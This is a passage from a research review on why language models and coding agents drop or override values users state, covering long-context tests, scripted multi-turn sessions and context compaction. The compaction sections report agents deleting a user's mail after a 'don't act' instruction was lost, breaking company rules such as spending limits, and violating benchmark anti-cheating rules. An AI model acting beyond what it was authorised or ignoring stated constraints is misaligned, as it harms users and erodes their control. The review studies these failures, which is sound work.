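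The models used the first quarter of the sentences most and the last quarter least. Encyclopedia articles tend to put important facts first, so the researchers shuffled the sentences for 450 questions, but the pattern shifted by only about 5 percent. The models may be neglecting later text, or, less worryingly, they may start a short description with the facts at the top of the list and stop when the answer seems long enough, whether or not the sentences are shuffled.

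In English, most of the models drew 70 to 75 percent of their facts from the context once it was long enough, but the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and Qwen3-235B, drew only about 55 percent. In every model the share rose as the context grew. The added sentences were all about the topic, so a longer context gave the models more to use. Fu and colleagues found what looks like the opposite, but they added text that was useless for the question. A claim about how length affects a prior therefore makes little sense unless it specifies what the added text contains.

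Tao and colleagues also swapped the names of people and places in some contexts to make the sentences false. The share of facts that the models took from the context then dropped from 76 to 65 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and from 72 to 69 percent for GPT-4o. Facts from outside the context were most common towards the end of a response. Models may rely more on memory as they write, or they may simply have used up the facts they were given.

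If the preference for earlier text applies to instructions, a timeout in the user's first message has an advantage over a correction added later. The experiment used only 50 sentences, so it can't show what happens to a message 200,000 tokens back. Good placement also doesn't seem to fully protect information from the effects of long inputs. Du and colleagues put the facts at the beginning in one test and right before the question in another. These are usually the easiest places to retrieve from, but the small models did worse with long inputs in both tests.

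### Scores of recent models on long inputs

Most of the experiments above used small models, and the largest commercial models have improved quickly since 2025. MRCR is a common test of how well models handle long inputs. LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR* describes a test in which the model reads a long artificial conversation that repeats the same request several times, then must reproduce the answer to one specific instance. The hard version contains eight such instances, called needles.

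In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* compared three models that accept about a million tokens and found large differences between them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives scores for two newer models from September.

| Model | 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | Up to 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% |
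| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% |

In the last column, the figures for Gemini and Claude are for inputs of 1 million tokens, and the others are for inputs between 512,000 and 1 million tokens. All five models are older than Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents as the company's new frontier model.

GraphWalks fills the prompt with a long list of connections between points. In one version, the model has to name all the points that lead directly to a given one. In a harder version, it has to follow the connections outwards over several steps. A score of 100 means that the model's list is complete and contains nothing extra. Agentpedia, a website about coding agents, quotes scores from Anthropic's own report on its models. On the harder version, Claude Mythos 5's score fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at 1 million, and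 Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 85.9 to 68.1. Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the direct version at 1 million tokens.

After seeing the GPT-6 Astra results, the software developer Simon Willison wrote that OpenAI may have "vanquished" a persistent problem with long contexts. This seems fair for retrieval. MRCR contains the kind of competition that Liu found damaging, since its eight requests differ only in their order. A model that reproduces the right answer from nearly a million tokens can evidently resist much dilution as well. If such a model replaces a timeout that is still in its context, an inability to retrieve the number is now a less likely explanation.

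The score is much weaker evidence of whether the model will use an atypical value. In MRCR, the model is told which item to retrieve. A coding agent adding a file isn't told to look up what the user said about timeouts, so it has to recognise that an old message applies. The hybrid test by Fu and colleagues showed that this kind of step can matter a lot, at least in smaller models.

The items in MRCR also have no typical alternative. If a model fails to find the third answer to a repeated request, it has no usual third answer from training to substitute. With the timeout, it can fall back on the typical 30 whenever the influence of 47 weakens. ClashEval, discussed earlier, found models giving the drug dose they had learned in training even with the reference document in the prompt, so a model can still answer from its prior when retrieval succeeds.

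Using a value can also be harder than finding it. Du and colleagues showed this for small models, and the two GraphWalks scores for Claude Mythos 5 suggest that it is still true for much stronger ones. An agent that remembers the 47 perfectly still has to apply it to every request to one supplier, and not to requests to other suppliers.

GPT-6 Astra almost always followed the redefinitions in Wu and Xiao's short prompts, and in a separate test it scored 96.3 percent on retrieval from nearly a million tokens. Multiplying the two rates doesn't give the rate at which it would follow a redefinition from half a million tokens back. In the short prompts, the new meaning was right beside the question and may have outweighed the prior by a wide margin. Neither score measures how much of that margin remains when the redefinition is far back in the context and the task no longer mentions it.

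## Simulated sessions of many turns

Most of the prompts in the last section left out the model's own earlier replies, which every session contains. To study the effect of those replies, researchers script conversations of many turns (a turn is one user message and the model's reply) and check the output at chosen points.

### Rules that require and rules that forbid

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in 4,416 scripted sessions. In each session, the model had to help a team find out why a web application kept losing contact with one of its servers. On turn 2, it read a file containing eight rules. Three required it to add something to every reply, such as the incident number INC-08453, and five forbade common habits such as bullet points. After several routine requests, the model had to write a long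 report on the incident at turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, and software checked the report against all eight rules.

The table shows the percentage of reports from Mistral Large 3 that obeyed each rule, with 30 sessions behind each figure.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| End with an audit tag | 100 | 93 | 100 |
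| No bullet points | 73 | 33 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 77 | 53 |
| No headings | 100 | 93 | 87 |
| No first person | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| Never write "however" | 100 | 97 | 100 |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist. The ban on bullet points fits this well and the ban on code blocks fairly well, but the other three prohibitions barely weakened. The requirements didn't hold in every model either. Qwen 3.5 added the audit tag to fewer than half of its reports at every depth. Nemotron 120B included the incident number in only 37 percent of reports at turn 5, but in all of them at turn 25. Lists and code excerpts suit a long incident report, which may be why those two prohibitions weakened most.

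Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, obeyed all eight rules in all of these sessions, so the script and scoring don't make a decline inevitable. Gamage could not establish why this model didn't decline. For eight of the 12 models, the only record is whether each report broke any rule. Among these models, the share of reports that broke at least one rule rose from 3 to 47 percent between turns 5 and 25 for Llama 3.3 70B, fell from 10 to 3 percent for GPT-4.1, and was 100 percent throughout for GPT-4o-mini.

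The incident number is the closest thing in this test to a stated value, but the models' perfect score on it is weak evidence that they preserve exact numbers. The software accepted "INC-" followed by any five digits, so a wrong number would have passed. An incident number also has no typical alternative, and the model had to repeat it in every reply. By contrast, a timeout of 47 seconds may not come up again for two hours, and the model then has to both write 47 and avoid the usual 30.

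### Lost attention or copied mistakes?

Gamage hypothesizes that the decline comes from the dilution of attention described earlier, in which the file of rules loses influence as text accumulates. Gamage did not measure attention, because most of the models ran on commercial services that don't reveal it.

The control conditions give mixed support to the idea that accumulated text reduces obedience. In the sessions described above, the model had three tools. In a second condition, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, which should have reduced obedience further. With the added descriptions, the share of Qwen's reports free of bullet points at turn 5 fell from 60 to 10 percent. Mistral's share at turn 5 fell from 73 to 50 percent, but from turn 10 onwards the extra text made no consistent difference, and at turn 25 the share was 20 percent in both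 conditions.

A third condition used tool descriptions of similar length with no cloud-computing content. Gamage ran it on only two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and estimates that content rather than length caused 62 percent of the added failures in Gemini and all of them in Llama. Gamage tracked compliance with individual rules only in other models, so the cause of Mistral's decline is still unknown.

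Imitation is another possible cause, since one reply with bullet points makes the next slip more likely. Suppose that Mistral has the same small chance of a first slip on every turn, and that after one slip it always uses bullet points. A chance of about 6 percent per turn would produce the drop Gamage measured, from 73 percent at turn 5 to 20 percent at turn 25. It also predicts 53, 43, 36 and 28 percent at turns 10, 13, 16 and 20, where Gamage measured 53, 37, 33 and 27. So a steady decline can appear even if the rule keeps its full influence. A gradual loss of attention could produce the same curve, so the fit doesn't show which explanation is right.

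Imitation would also explain why models keep following requirements, since every correct reply adds another copy of the incident number. Gamage objects that models should then have followed the requirements closely from the start, which Nemotron did not. But at turn 5 there are few correct replies to copy, and a rise from 37 to 100 percent is roughly what one would expect as they build up. Qwen's audit tag is harder to explain this way, because it never became more common. Gemma's results fit easily, because it never slipped and so had no slips to copy.

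Gamage proposes a test that would distinguish between the explanations, but leaves it to future work. An experimenter would take a session at a late turn and replace the model's earlier replies with ones that obey every rule. If obedience recovered, the earlier slips had caused the drop, but if it stayed low, the accumulated text would be the more likely cause.

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) did something similar with real conversations in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, but studied the quality of answers rather than obedience to rules. They gave four models the user's messages with the earlier replies in full, shortened to one sentence each, or removed. The models often answered better with the one-sentence versions than with the full replies. Removing the replies lowered quality modestly in the main test.

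In one of their examples, a user asked for a program that used UMAP, a method for drawing complex data as a flat map, and the model chose a distance measure called Jaccard. Three turns later, the user asked for a different method, t-SNE. With its earlier code in the context, the model carried over the Jaccard setting and introduced a bug, but without that code it wrote a correct program. The user had not stated a distance measure, so the model copied its own earlier choice but did not override one of the user's.

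### Assumptions that outlast the missing detail

Unlike in the cases so far, a user may state a value only after the agent has assumed one. For example, a user asks for a client for the supplier's server, the agent writes it with a 30-second timeout, and the user then mentions that the timeout has to be 47 seconds. If the agent leaves the timeout at 30 anywhere the new instruction covers, it has overridden the stated value with its earlier assumption.

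Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, measured how much damage this order of events can do. They split complete instructions from existing tests into pieces. In one example, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60, which takes five hours. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then supplies the other facts one at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting would give three hours.

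A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user, choosing which piece to reveal next and rewording it to fit the conversation. Laban and colleagues did not tell the tested models that details were missing. The models could attempt an answer at every turn, and the researchers counted the best attempt, which gave the conversations an advantage over a single message.

They ran three versions of each task. The model received the original instruction, or all the pieces as a list in one message, or at most one piece per turn. These are the scores of GPT-4.1 on the four tasks with right or wrong answers, in percent:

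| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python function | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database query | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Tool calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |

Across 15 models and six tasks, scores were on average 39 percent lower in conversation than with the original instruction. With the list of pieces, scores were only about 5 percent lower, so the rewording explains little of the drop. Length also explains little of it, since most conversations fitted within 8,000 tokens.

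Models could often still solve the tasks. Each model tried every instruction ten times, and its best runs were only 16 percent worse in conversation. The gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points on a scale of 100. Even when the models always chose the most probable token, a gap of about 30 points remained. Laban and colleagues attribute this to small early differences that grow as the conversation continues.

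In the study's transcripts, a run goes wrong when the model offers a full solution too early, fills the gaps with assumptions, and then builds on that solution instead of starting again when the real details arrive. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. The two reasoning models in the study wrote replies about a third longer than the others and did no better. Even when the user finally restated every detail in one message, scores stayed below those for a complete instruction given at the start.

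*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the drop to a gap between what users express and what models understand them to mean, rather than to a weakness in the models' abilities. It proposes a second model that turns vague messages into explicit instructions. Under either explanation, a model can assume a detail the user never gave and fail to abandon it.

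The scores behind the 39 percent count every wrong answer, so the figure is not a rate of overrides. If the model answered "three hours" even though the user had mentioned the melting, that would be a prior-consistent error, but the scores also count bad arithmetic and faulty code. To isolate overrides, the researchers would have to stop each conversation just before a detail arrived, record what the model assumed, and check whether the final answer still contained that assumption.

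Models do better when a user explicitly changes a standing rule. In a small test by Zhu and Yuan, the user withdrew or replaced a rule partway through a conversation, for example by changing the word that had to end each reply from END to DONE. The models followed the old rule in only 1 of 35 replies. Replacing one word in a rule is much easier than revising a program whose structure depends on an early guess. The user also announced the change, whereas in the split instructions the model had to notice for itself that a new fact contradicted something it had assumed.

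A user can state the contradiction explicitly by saying that the file contains 30 but should contain 47. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models struggled to correct themselves without outside feedback but could often fix an error once told where it was.

### Knowing a rule and applying it

In another example from Zhu and Yuan's study, a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product priced above $50. Eight turns later, the model recommended a pair of Sony headphones and gave their price, $349, in the same sentence. The limit was a stated value, and the headphones are a popular choice that a model might well suggest to a user with no price limit. Zhu and Yuan did not ask the same question without the limit, so it is unknown whether the prior produced this answer.

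In the main test, models could restate the rule in 88.6 percent of the cases where they had failed. Recall was much lower in a smaller check of two models, with ten conversations each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 restated the rule once and Gemini 3.1 Pro never did, although Gemini had restated it in 43 of its 47 failures in the main test. In one case, Claude followed the rule but refused to say what it was. The models were asked to list all their active instructions, which they may decline to do for reasons unrelated to memory. A failed recall check therefore doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the rule, and the 88.6 percent figure probably depends on how the question is worded.

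A model can also know a rule but apply it to the wrong thing. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* calls this binding drift. The goal and the object it concerns are both in the context, but the agent loses the connection between them. For example, it might remember the 47 but set it for a different supplier. In commitment drift, the intention itself disappears from later contexts, as when a summary omits the timeout. Restating the connection might fix binding drift, but fixing commitment drift requires a record of the intention outside the model's context.

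To separate the two failures, the researcher built an agent that played simple video games using a plan stored outside the model. Removing the store raised the share of steps on which the agent abandoned the plan from 0 to 100 percent, while the share on which it followed the plan but hit the wrong object stayed at 0. Both numbers partly follow from the design, which makes them less informative. Without the store, the agent never saw the plan against which its steps were scored, so it could hardly have followed it. In every version, ordinary code checked where each action landed, which left the model little opportunity to confuse objects. The main comparison had three runs per version on one game, and no version completed a level in any of the project's 52 runs. The distinction is useful for diagnosis, but the experiment tested plans the agent had made for itself, so it can't show how often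 either failure affects a value that a user stated.

### Does drift grow as the session continues?

The clearest sign of gradual decline in these studies is that Mistral and Qwen used bullet points increasingly often. Zhu and Yuan found almost no decline over short conversations. Averaged over seven models, 90.9 percent of replies were satisfactory at turn 3 and 90.0 percent at turn 12.

The longer tests gave conflicting results. In a pilot with 40 conversations, GPT-5.4's score fell from 96 percent at turn 12 to 82.5 percent at turn 50, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 54 to 32.5 percent. In a second test with 12 conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 92 percent at turn 12, 100 percent at turn 30 and 92 percent at turn 50. A single failure changes a score in the second test by 8 points, so that test could easily miss a moderate decline. But the pilot also counted a reply as a failure if it obeyed the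 rule but answered the current question badly, whereas the second test scored only whether the reply obeyed the rule. Some of GPT-5.4's decline in the pilot may therefore be due to worse answers.

Laban and colleagues split 31 instructions into two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's gap between good and bad runs was 19 points when the instruction came in a single message, 49 points when it was split into two pieces and 71 points when it was split into eight, so more than half of the increase came from the first split.

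*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looked for gradual change in models' replies over 57 real sessions that users had donated, mostly software work with Claude Code or Codex CLI. The longest had 2,484 user turns. The researchers copied the conversation at various points and, in the copy, asked the model an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. In a new conversation, a model would typically answer that it has no preferences, but after a long coding session it might answer "Python". A judge model rated from 0 to 3 how closely each reply matched the usual manner of an assistant. The researchers compared this rating with the same model's rating after meaningless filler of equal length.

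On one long session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower after the real conversation than after the filler. Across all 57 sessions, the difference was already there at the first checkpoint, a tenth of the way through, and then shrank slightly. Compaction had almost no effect on it, with an average change of 0.03 points over 169 compactions.

The result is evidence against slow accumulation, with some reservations. In most of the tests, the model read only about 30,000 characters of the session, so a later checkpoint did not mean a longer context. A repeat with uncut sessions gave the same pattern, however. The size of the effect also depended heavily on the judge. Five judge models disagreed even on its direction, and their pooled estimate was close to zero. The ranking of the tested models was more stable.

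The persona drift that Ding and colleagues describe is a change of style, and it may be another case of imitation. Text from unrelated sessions, or from the same session in shuffled order, had a similar effect, while filler did not. A model can pick up the brisk tone of a coding transcript within a few pages and change little after that. It could adopt that tone and still use every number the user gave. In one test on three models, the real history made the details of the next tool call, such as file paths, more accurate than an unrelated history did. The researchers attribute this to the task information in the history, but the gain was clear for only one model once they counted unreadable calls as failures.

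Goals lasted even better than style. In *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026), coding agents built browser games from specifications of 2,500 to 5,100 words, starting with an empty folder. A typical build took several hours and around a thousand model calls, with several compactions. The researchers divided each run into quarters and had a reviewing model judge whether a sample of the agent's actions still served the task.

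Over whole runs, between 96 and 100 percent of the sampled actions did. The table shows the results for the largest games, where runs were longest:

| Model | First quarter | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 84.5% | 94.0% | 98.8% | 96.2% |

Kimi K3 was least focused at the beginning, whereas with gradual drift it would have been least focused at the end. GPT-6.1 Sol departed from its initial plan more often in the last quarter of these runs, but nearly all of that work still served the goal, usually because the scope had been extended with approval. The few real violations were mostly of instructions about how to work, such as when an agent started writing code after being asked only for a plan.

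These runs are far longer than any of the scripted conversations and use more recent models than Gamage's, so they are strong evidence that current agents can stay on a task for hours. However, a goal is probably easier to retain than a single number. Every file in a half-built racing game reminds the agent that it is building a racing game, and the agents wrote a detailed plan at the start, but most of those files contain nothing that would remind an agent of one particular setting.

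The reviewing model also judged whether an action served the task without checking that it used the right values. In an example from Bai and colleagues, a specification sets the wind-up before an attack at 30 percent of the attack cycle. If an agent wrote 50 percent, the review would still count the action as on target because the agent was working on the right game. Separate tests of the finished code did check such requirements, and the best model scored 64.7 out of 100. Missing features, bugs and wrong numbers all lower that score, so an agent could lose points for an override even if it didn't affect the goal ratings.

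## Experiments on compaction

The game-building agents in the last section kept to their goal through several compactions, but individual instructions are lost more often. Summaries usually include what the agent is building but often leave out rules about how to build it. An agent that has lost a rule tends to act as if it had never been given one.

### How a session becomes a summary

The application checks the length of the context after each reply from the model. Once the length passes a threshold, such as 100,000 tokens in a 128,000-token window, the application asks a model, often the same one, to summarise the conversation. It then starts a new context containing the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.

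Applications differ in what they exempt from compaction. The system in *Avalon-M1* (2026) first replaces old tool results with a placeholder. If that doesn't free enough space, it summarises the older part of the conversation and places the agent's mandate ahead of the summary. Salle and colleagues used OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, in a setup where the summary replaces even the user's first message. Whether an instruction about a 47-second timeout is at risk could therefore depend on the product.

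Summaries also stay short when they replace much longer sessions. In tests for *Lost in Context Compaction*, gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, summarized tool-use sessions of 10,000 tokens in 533 tokens on average and those of 100,000 tokens in 631, which left much less room for each detail of the longer sessions.

What the summariser keeps depends partly on the application's prompt. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) collected 29 summary prompts from widely used agent systems. Of these, 18 include an instruction to keep the user's goals or constraints, two include a weaker instruction, and nine include none. The survey leaves out Claude Code because Anthropic doesn't publish its prompt.

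The prompt that Salle and colleagues used requests "constraints, or preferences that should persist", but the summaries still dropped many. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without a constraint, though not correctly. In the timeout example, the next step is the billing module, for which the agent needs file names and test results. The timeout value of 47 matters only when another file calls the supplier, and nothing indicates this when the model writes the summary.

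A summary can also keep a constraint but change its meaning. Min and Chen traced 35 failed runs of an agent on everyday tasks in simulated apps. In 29 of them, the agent failed by acting on a specific entry in the summary, and in 15 of those, the entry had reworded the user's request in a way that changed its meaning. One user wanted to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary recorded the next step as sending the movie list, and the agent sent every title it had found, even though the original request was still in its context. The runs came from only ten scenarios, but they show that a summary, like a project file, can supply a wrong value for the agent to copy.

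### The inbox test

*Lost in Context Compaction* opens with an experiment modelled on a real incident, described in the next section, in which an agent deleted a user's email. The researchers gave gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 messages, about 157,000 tokens. They asked it to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, adding "don't act until I tell you to". The application compacted the context once it passed 100,000 tokens, and the compaction prompt included a section for constraints and preferences. The researchers then sent scripted messages such as "Keep going", none of which authorised a deletion.

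No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterwards, agents deleted mail in 30 of 100 sessions. These were 28 of the 75 sessions whose summaries lost the constraint and 2 of the 25 whose summaries kept it.

| Constraint in the summary | Sessions | Sessions with deletions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | 75 | 28 | 37% |
| Kept | 25 | 2 | 8% |

Deletions were almost five times as common when the summary omitted the constraint. But the 100 sessions shared only 20 summaries, each continued with five different messages, so the comparison is really between 15 summaries without the constraint and five with it. At least one summary also changed the task from making suggestions to deleting promotional mail and spam, so the missing constraint may not explain every deletion.

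In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) ran sessions that began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, and ended with a request that would break it. GLM-5.1, an open Chinese model, broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when it worked from a summary that omitted the rule. When Chen put the rule back into the same summary, the model never broke it. The model also never broke the rule with the full conversation in view, although that conversation was only 5,900 tokens long.

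Whether an agent broke company rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7 percent of runs with its own summaries and in 53 percent with summaries by DeepSeek-V4. DeepSeek-V4 broke them in 93 percent of runs with its own summaries and in 13 percent with GLM-5.1's. Each figure comes from only 15 runs, but the differences are large.

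### How many constraints survive

The main test in *Lost in Context Compaction* covers 15 constraints of five types. They specify what the agent may do, what information it may use or reveal, how it must work, which of several equally good options it should pick, and what form its answers take. The researchers added each constraint to the first user message of 50 long conversations in each of three settings, then had GPT-5.4 judge whether the summary still stated it. A person checked 50 of these judgments and agreed with all of them.

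On average, 17 percent of the constraints survived across eight compaction methods. Two of the methods write no summary. One keeps only the last five turns and the other deletes individual tokens, and both lost nearly all the constraints. The other six retained about 23 percent on average, but the differences between them are more informative than the average. The table shows the percentage retained by some of these summarisers, with and without a section for constraints in the prompt.

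| Summariser | Section for constraints? | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | No | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | No | 19 | 8 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Yes | 36 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | No | 54 | 26 | 28 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Yes | 88 | 98 | 7 |

GPT-5.4-mini did much better than the open models, even though the conversations it was given were about twice as long. All the summarisers did poorly on the chats, which are the least realistic material. The researchers built each chat by joining about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser might treat a request in the first conversation as no longer relevant. However, each constraint began with "For the rest of this session", which should have prevented that.

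Compaction also lost most of the constraints that real people had written. The researchers found 126 of them in GitHub issues, which are public bug reports and feature requests, and paired them with the sessions in which coding agents had resolved the issues. The best method kept 28.6 percent of the constraints. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5 percent, because some agents had restated the constraint while they worked.

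Length and position both mattered. These are the percentages that gpt-oss-120b kept in the tool-use sessions when the prompt had a section for constraints:

| Where the user stated the constraint | 50,000-token session | 100,000-token session |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 59 | 36 |
| Middle message | 70 | 57 |
| Last message | 81 | 80 |

In sessions of 10,000 tokens, the summaries kept about 90 percent of constraints even when they appeared in the first message. The researchers attribute the effect of position to distance from the request for a summary, which comes at the end of the conversation. The beginning, where a user is likely to mention a timeout, is therefore the worst place for a constraint, although it is usually one of the best in retrieval tests.

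Changing the constraint's wording helped to a limited extent. Starting it with "This is an important constraint" raised retention in the same setting from 24 to 38 percent. Using "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36 percent, and using both phrases raised it to 37 percent.

### What the agent does without the constraint

An agent may do what the user wanted without being told, so we can't predict its behavior from retention alone. *Lost in Context Compaction* therefore includes a baseline in which the user never gave the constraint. In the main test, the model chose between two responses, only one of which obeyed the constraint. In the tool-use sessions, gpt-oss-120b chose that response 46 percent of the time in the baseline, 58 percent after summarizing the session itself with the general prompt, and 98 percent when the constraint was placed after the summary.

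A compliance rate of 58 percent sounds as if most constraints still worked, but most of it is the baseline. The researchers correct for this with a measure called effective retention:

effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance with no constraint) / (compliance with the constraint added after the summary − compliance with no constraint)

With these numbers it is about 12/52, or 24 percent.

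The pattern was clearer when the model could write its own reply or call a tool. For six constraints whose effect is easy to see in a reply, the compliance rates were:

| What the model could read | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full session, constraint never given | 28% |
| Full session with the constraint | 73% |
| Summary of that session | 32% |
| Summary, with the constraint added after it | 99.7% |

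After compaction, the model behaved much as if the user had never given the constraint. In these cases it relied on its prior because it could no longer see the constraint, rather than overriding a visible instruction. The figures exclude replies that the judge couldn't classify.

The result in the second row is closer to an override, because the constraint was still in the context, 100,000 tokens back, and the model broke it about a quarter of the time. The test doesn't show whether the model failed to retrieve the constraint or retrieved it and did the usual thing anyway.

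The harm from losing a constraint depends on what the model would do by default. Chen compared company rules, such as a limit on spending, with safety norms that models have mostly learned in training, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Across seven models, compaction raised violations of company rules from 0 to 50 percent, but raised violations of safety norms by only 6 percentage points. Violations of a $100 spending limit, the closest of Chen's rules to a stated value, rose by 43 points.

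Losing the natural constraints from GitHub usually did little harm. The method that deletes individual tokens kept less than 1 percent of them, yet the model still chose the obedient response 80 percent of the time. Many of these constraints probably matched what a competent programmer would do anyway, and the model may have inferred others from the work already in the session. By contrast, a model with no instruction would almost never choose a 47-second timeout.

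### Why benchmarks can miss the loss

Salle and colleagues ran coding agents on three benchmarks with tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a research paper or rebuilding a program from its documentation. They varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores hardly changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, even though GPT-5.4 compacted about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest. The older GPT-5.3-Codex did worse with early compaction on one benchmark and possibly on a second.

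The summaries still omitted rules. The program-building benchmark has three rules against cheating: no copying of the original program, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.9 of these rules and the tenth omitted 1.9. Later summaries build on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely comes back. The mix of models may also explain part of the increase. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7 rules per summary, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 4.6, and Codex compacted much more often at low thresholds, so it counts for more in the later averages.

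Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks "compaction-friendly". The objective is fixed, no user adds instructions, and the agent's progress is saved in files it can reread. A score that counts passed tests therefore measures what survives compaction best.

In *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much files can make up for history lost in compaction. They took tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, had one of 12 recent models compress the history to a tenth of its length partway through, and let the agent finish. It succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, and 68.5 percent with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the 12. Recent models evidently still lose information that matters, although the agent had only as many steps left as the original run had needed, so any repeated work could also cause a failure. On coding tasks, an agent that received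 only the current files and no history still finished between 58 and 72 percent of the time. The agent received the original task instruction again after each compaction, so the benchmark can't show whether a summary would have lost a constraint stated there.

To see what happens when users do add instructions, Salle and colleagues examined 44 real coding sessions that contained a compaction. A language model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before the compaction, and another model judged whether the next summary preserved each one. The judge was told that a human had validated the list, but the description of the method mentions only models. The summaries kept 81 percent of the constraints, or about 75 percent according to a second judge. They lost 6 percent of the requirements about what to build, but 36 percent of the instructions about how to work and 37 percent of those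 about what to leave alone.

An overall loss of 19 to 25 percent is far below the losses in *Lost in Context Compaction*, but the material differs. The largest group of constraints in the real sessions described the product itself, which summaries keep well, and the sessions came from Claude Code, not from small open models. The artificial test also put every constraint in the worst position. The lower losses are probably a better guide to everyday coding, and the higher ones to what can happen to a side remark made early in a very long session.

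Dropped constraints led to few clear violations. Half of those dropped in the real sessions never became relevant again. Of those that did, agents violated 7 of 24 (29 percent), compared with 26 of 137 (19 percent) of the constraints that the summary had kept. On the program-building benchmark, agents went on to break a rule in 0.6 percent of cases when a summary had dropped it and 0.3 percent when it had not. Both differences could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 mostly broke rules before its first compaction, while they were still in its context. The inbox test and Chen's sessions produced much stronger effects because the next step in each led directly to the forbidden action.

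### Tests of exact numbers and names

In *Facts as First-Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) tested whether compaction preserves numbers and versions to use in the work, a kind of value not found among the 15 constraints in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They scattered 20 project decisions through an 88-turn conversation, each stated once and each different from the usual choice, such as a retry limit of 7 instead of 3, a response-time target of 73 milliseconds instead of 100, and Python 3.11 instead of 3.12. Then they had the model summarise the conversation, added more work, and had it summarise again. After one compaction, 91 percent of the decisions survived. This fell to 62 percent after two compactions and 46 percent after three.

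Zahn and Chana conclude that the model silently returns to the defaults. That is plausible, but they classify the decisions only as correct, partly correct or lost. They don't count how often the model used 3 retries after losing the stated value of 7, so their results show that decisions were lost but not what the model used instead.

In a separate test, they compressed 2,000 invented facts about drugs into a short summary and asked about 20 of them. The model answered 40 percent correctly, said it didn't have the information for the other 60 percent, and invented no values. A model can say it doesn't know when asked for a lost number, but it has to put some number in a retry loop, so honest answers about a lost value don't rule out a silent default in the code. The size of the loss is less certain, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered none of the questions in another of their tests with much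 milder compression.

The real coding sessions provide a little evidence about exact values in use. Salle and colleagues put literal values, such as timeouts, ports and field names, in a separate category, and 42 of these became relevant again after a compaction. The summaries had dropped 5 of them, and agents violated 2 of those 5. Agents also violated 8 of the 37 that the summaries had kept, so most of the violations followed a summary that the judge thought had preserved the constraint. The judge accepted a clear implication as enough, so some of those summaries may have left out the exact value. The counts also don't show whether the agent replaced the value with a typical one or made some other mistake.

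## Observations of deployed agents

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote most of the instructions and chose when to test them. Records of real sessions show which instructions developers give and which failures they notice, but rarely show why an agent used the wrong value.

### What developers object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects. The developers used tools that log conversations with coding agents, and made the logs public. About 12,200 sessions took place in code editors such as Cursor, and about 8,300 on the command line, mostly with Claude Code.

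The researchers counted a failure only if the developer visibly objected to it. GPT-5.4 read each session and listed episodes in which the agent departed from what the developer had asked for or meant, with quotations as evidence. A second pass discarded nearly half of the 29,896 candidates, usually because the developer had not objected or because the claim depended on files or actions missing from the log. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining 16,118 episodes and accepted 93 percent of those they checked.

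The table gives the share of episodes that showed each of the seven forms. The columns add up to more than 100% because an episode could show more than one form.

| What the agent did | All sessions | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violated an explicit constraint | 38% | 32% | 49% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% | 28% | 24% |
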